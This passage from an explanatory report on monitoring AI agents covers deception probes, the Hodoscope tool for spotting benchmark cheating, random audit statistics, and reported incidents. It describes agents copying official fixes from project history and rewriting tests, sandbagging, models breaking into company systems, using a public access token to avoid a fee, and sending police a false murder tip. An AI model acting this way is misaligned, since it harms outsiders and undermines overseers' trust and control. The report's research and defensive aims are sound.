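| Labelled posts only | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| The same, with translated copies and balanced classes | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Blending pairs of examples | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| Adversarial training | 0.496 | 0.487 |
| Learning from the detector's own confident guesses | 0.498 | 0.488 |

The first two rows use no adaptation, so each gives one average for all unfamiliar groups. Ludwig and colleagues report an improvement of up to 10.7%, but about half of that comes from balancing the classes and adding copies of the labelled posts that were translated into another language and back. Adaptation added at most 2.3 points for the group with unlabelled posts and about 1 point for the group with none.

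Using the detector's own guesses as labels can also reinforce its mistakes. A detector adapted in this way from race to religion had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on religion, slightly below the 0.52 of the simplest detector. The adapted detector treated the phrase "hate jews" as evidence that a text was not hate speech.

#### Keeping only some of a probe's inputs

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restrict what a probe can learn from. They describe a model's activations by principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Some may reflect honesty and others the style of the training dataset. Their method needs no data from the new setting:

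1. Compute the 100 largest components of the activations on the training data, here deceptive and honest roleplays.
2. For each component, show a language model the eight training examples that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest.
3. Have the language model describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other settings.
4. Rate everything twice, keep the components that get the top observed score both times (19 of the 100), and train the probe on those alone.

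For comparison, they also searched for the best components with labelled examples from each new dataset. The scores are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test dataset | All activations | Components the language model chose | Components chosen with labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that hide insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

A third dataset, in which a model denies insider trading when asked, was uninformative because ordinary probes already scored 0.874.

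If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the method raises recall at a 5% false positive rate from about 19% to 51% on the insider trading reports, but only from about 10% to 15% on sandbagging, which is too little to make the probe useful. The last column shows that components from the roleplay data can support a much better sandbagging probe, but finding them required labelled examples of sandbagging. The method is worth trying, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one model and one training dataset, which is not enough evidence to rely on it yet.

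### What each method needs before a new misbehaviour appears

A developer can collect unlabelled traffic from a new tool or customer in a day. But if a new kind of misbehaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 transcripts, a million transcripts contain about ten cases. Adapting the detector to this traffic would teach it almost entirely what harmless transcripts look like in the new setting.

| Method | Data needed from the new setting | Usable before the misbehaviour appears? |
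|---|---|---|
| Prompted detector | none | yes |
| Checklist and decision tree | none, but labelled data from elsewhere | yes |
| Fine-tuned embedding model | none, but labelled data from elsewhere | yes |
| Components rated by a language model | none, but labelled data from elsewhere | yes |
| Training on missing words | unlabelled text | for a new setting, not a new misbehaviour |
| Pivots, adversarial adaptation, the detector's own guesses | unlabelled examples | for a new setting, not a new misbehaviour |
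| Components chosen with test labels | labelled examples | no |

### A decision procedure

1. Check that the definition is stable. Have two people label 100 cases independently. If they often disagree, or the policy is about to change, use a prompted detector or a checklist for now. After a change of policy, a developer can relabel the training cases and refit the checklist's tree almost instantly from the stored answers, as long as the questions still cover the policy. A fine-tuned model needs a new training run.
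2. Count the independent labelled cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses roughly 5,000 transcripts per model to train lie probes, but they come from only about 450 statements. Transcripts about the same statement belong on the same side of any split. With no labels, use a prompted detector. With a few hundred, use some to choose its wording and the rest to test it, or fit a checklist's tree or a linear probe. With thousands that cover the expected kinds of misbehaviour, fine-tune a model.
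3. Use all the access available. With the monitored model's activations, train a probe on varied data, and try selecting components if it transfers badly. With text alone, compare a fine-tuned embedding model with the strongest affordable prompted model. If the monitored model writes out its reasoning, give that to the prompted detector too. In *Did you lie?*, the trained liars that gave probes so much trouble had hidden beliefs that were visible in their reasoning. Other models may not reveal theirs.
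4. Work out the cost at full volume. With Mistral 24B, the ten-question checklist took 1.24 seconds per post on one workstation GPU. Checking 10 million posts a day would therefore occupy about 143 such GPUs. If a probe or small fine-tuned model first selects the most suspicious 1%, the checklist needs fewer than two, but it can't recover anything that the first detector missed.
5. Compare the remaining candidates on held-out datasets and held-out categories, at the false positive rate that reviewers can handle. If a fine-tuned detector wins on familiar misbehaviour and a prompted one on unfamiliar kinds, run both and review whatever either flags. With each threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless cases, the pair will flag at most 1%.

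## Searching for misbehaviour that no labelled example covers

Even a strong prompted detector can miss misbehaviour in a record it is given. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair faults in real software. Some agents had run "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official repair from the list. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such command to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, it labelled the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the cheating only after they described the exploit. This is a single case, and a hard one, because honest agents use the same command.

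When nobody has named a behaviour, there are no labelled examples of it, so the developer cannot run any of the earlier tests. The developer depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and has to decide which transcripts those people should read.

### Comparing groups of runs

Hodoscope is a tool for making that choice. It does not judge any action itself. It relies on the assumption that misbehaviour is more common in some groups of runs than in others, for example in one model's runs on a test that several models took. It works in five steps:

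1. Split each transcript into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as a command or an edit to a file.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of files and projects, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
3. Turn each summary into 3,072 numbers with an embedding model, then reduce these to a point on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together.
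4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and compare the groups.
5. Colour the areas where one group is unusually dense, and let people click on points there to read the original actions.

For a group g and a point p on the map, the comparison in the fourth step is

difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Hodoscope can also order the actions for review. It starts with the action where the difference is largest. After that it favours actions that combine a large difference with a long distance from everything already on the list, so that reviewers don't read the same command repeatedly.

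Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on about 63,000 actions from three tests. In one of these, Commit0, agents rewrite code that the test's creators have removed from a project. When the tool compared 15 models, commands that read a project's history stood out in the runs of one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The creators had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. This flaw in the test was previously unknown. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have lost five tasks and the other four models two each, so the smaller losses could be partly chance.

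The other two findings were already known. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. When Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with those on the original, solvable versions, they found separate clusters for rewriting the tests and for adding code that handles only the tested case. On SWE-bench, the "git log" commands of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 formed a visible cluster, although they made up only 2% of its actions.

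Each search took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. Other reviewers might need longer, because two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench and so knew what cheating on it looked like.

### Where the saving comes from

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They defined clear cases by fixed rules, such as any edit to a test file. These are averages over ten random halves of the data:

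| Runs | Share of actions that are clear cases | Random order | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without the group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 62 |
| iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 4 |

Hodoscope therefore reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. This factor depends heavily on how common the cheating was. A reviewer reading in random order needs to read about 1/s actions to find a case of cheating, where s is the share of actions that are cheating. On Commit0, random reading finds a case within about six actions, so no method could have reduced the reading more than sixfold.

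The group comparison made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, starting with the densest parts of the model's own map worked about as well, probably because the agents repeated the same few commands. When Zhong and colleagues looked for oddities instead, choosing actions only for being far apart on the map, they found the first case of misbehaviour after 11, 149 and 40 actions on the three tests, each time later than in random order.

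The counts leave out some of the reviewer's work. They start from the right group, but someone comparing 15 models does not know which one to read first. They also hold only if the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. A reviewer who needs more than one case will usually have to read further, since the first 20 actions on the ImpossibleBench list contained 1.2 clear cases on average.

The computing is cheap by comparison. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, or about $3,000 per million. Older, cheaper models worked about as well.

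### When misbehaviour is not distinctive

If every group misbehaves equally often, the comparison finds nothing. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied from the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the density of those commands would have been about the same in every group. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also fails if both misbehave in the same way and equally often. An operator with one model and one kind of task has no groups to compare, and can only start with the densest areas.

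Zhong and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. The rarest behaviour in their tests made up 1.1% of actions, far more common than the misbehaviour most monitors look for.

Because the map shows actions one at a time, it could also miss harm that arises from a sequence. An agent might read a customer's file for a good reason and later send an otherwise ordinary email that contains the file. Both actions would appear on the map among thousands of harmless ones.

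Once reviewers have found a new behaviour, developers can use the examples to retrain a detector or add them to a prompted detector's instructions. Adding them to the instructions can make detection worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating on ImpossibleBench to a prompt that already told the detector to look for cheating. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort. At a false positive rate of 5%, the stronger model's recall dropped from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular patterns and rely less on its broader judgement.

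### Random audits and the rule of three

Reading a random sample of transcripts requires no assumption about what misbehaviour looks like. A sample without any misbehaviour also limits how common it can be. If a share p of all transcripts contains misbehaviour, the chance that n random transcripts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

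because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. If people read 3,000 random transcripts and find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only a share r, the sample limits the rate of recognisable cases to 3/n, so the limit on all cases is 3/(rn):

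| Share of cases that reviewers recognise | Limit after 3,000 clean transcripts | Clean transcripts needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

The last row matters most for behaviour that nobody has named. A reviewer who regards "git log" as routine will pass every transcript that contains it, however many there are. An auditor can estimate r by hiding known cases among the transcripts, but this only measures how well the reviewer recognises known kinds of misbehaviour. A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently recognises half the cases, together they recognise 75%, and the limit falls from 6/n to 4/n.

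Random audits are good at finding common misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Anyone who read ten of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

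Random samples are nearly useless for finding very rare cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found those four and no others as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them. Even ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires reading 300,000 transcripts and finding no misbehaviour in them. At five minutes each, that is more than 12 years of work for one person.

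The limit also applies only to the transcripts from which the sample came. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, it found the fourth incident among transcripts it had overlooked, so a larger sample from the original set could not have revealed it.

Unlike an audit, the search of 481 million transcripts first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Such a search can find very rare events, but only if they leave the expected signs and the reviewing model identifies them as misbehaviour.

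### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about the murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

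The tip is hard to place in an existing category. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The statement was false, but Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, so a lie detector trained on deliberate deception might miss it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, and the tip falls under the submission of sensitive forms on real websites.

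The company learned of the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own test logs. The company found this and similar problems in a review of model activity that had begun in July, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The police heard about the tip on 7 October, nine days after the company did, and called the delay unacceptable. The tip had gone to spam, so no homicide investigator had read it.

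Hodoscope would probably not have found the tip sooner. A single submission doesn't form a cluster, and a summary without specific names might be no more detailed than "the agent filled in a web form", which would place it among harmless submissions. A monitor built for an earlier kind of incident might not have helped either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a model when it aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 did none of these things, and its internet access was expected because its task was to use the web.

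Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report. But the developers already knew those cases when they tested the tools, so the result does not measure how well the tools would handle unfamiliar actions.

### Who reports an AI agent?

Abuse on a social media platform usually has readers, and someone who feels threatened by an unfamiliar phrase can report the post without knowing what kind of abuse it is. A moderator who sees the phrase in several reports can then define a new category. Moderation decisions also show researchers where to look. In Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia data, personal attacks were about 19 times as common among comments from blocked users as among random comments. Searching blocked users' comments therefore saved about as much reading as Hodoscope did in its best result, although those users had been blocked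 for a kind of abuse that already had a name.

Reports are least likely when everyone who sees the abuse approves of it, as in a closed group of like-minded users. An AI agent's user can also be unlikely to report misbehaviour. In another case from Anthropic's October report, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project and used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. A user in that position gets the data and may never see how the agent obtained it. In an automated test, such as the one that produced the police tip, there may be no user to report anything.

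The people affected often don't notice either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them. None of the organisations affected by the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had detected them before hearing from the company, according to Fortune (2026). Even someone who had read the tip would have found no name on it, no sign that an AI system had written it, and no indication of which company to contact.

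For now, outside evaluators and reviewers of the developer's logs do much of what users and moderators do on a platform. The UK's AI Security Institute reported Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in its own tests, and Anthropic came across the transcripts of the fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR. But evaluators see only runs they conduct themselves or are given, and the log review took more than two months to lead to the police tip.

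Operators could get more reports by having agents identify themselves and give a contact address whenever they write to an outsider. They could also show users a list of everything an agent sent or changed outside its own workspace. Neither measure would have exposed the police tip, because there was no user to see the list and the tip went to spam.

A more direct approach is to audit actions that affect outsiders, such as submitting a form. A program can find the submitted forms without judging whether any are wrong. Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 includes a submitted form. If people read a random 3,000 of those transcripts and find nothing wrong, the rate of harmful submissions is below about 1 in 1,000 among transcripts with forms, and so below about 1 in a million among all transcripts. To support the same limit by sampling from all traffic, they would have to read 3 million transcripts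 and find nothing wrong. Reviewers would still have to recognise a harmful submission, but an invented sighting in a murder case is much easier to recognise than a misused "git log".
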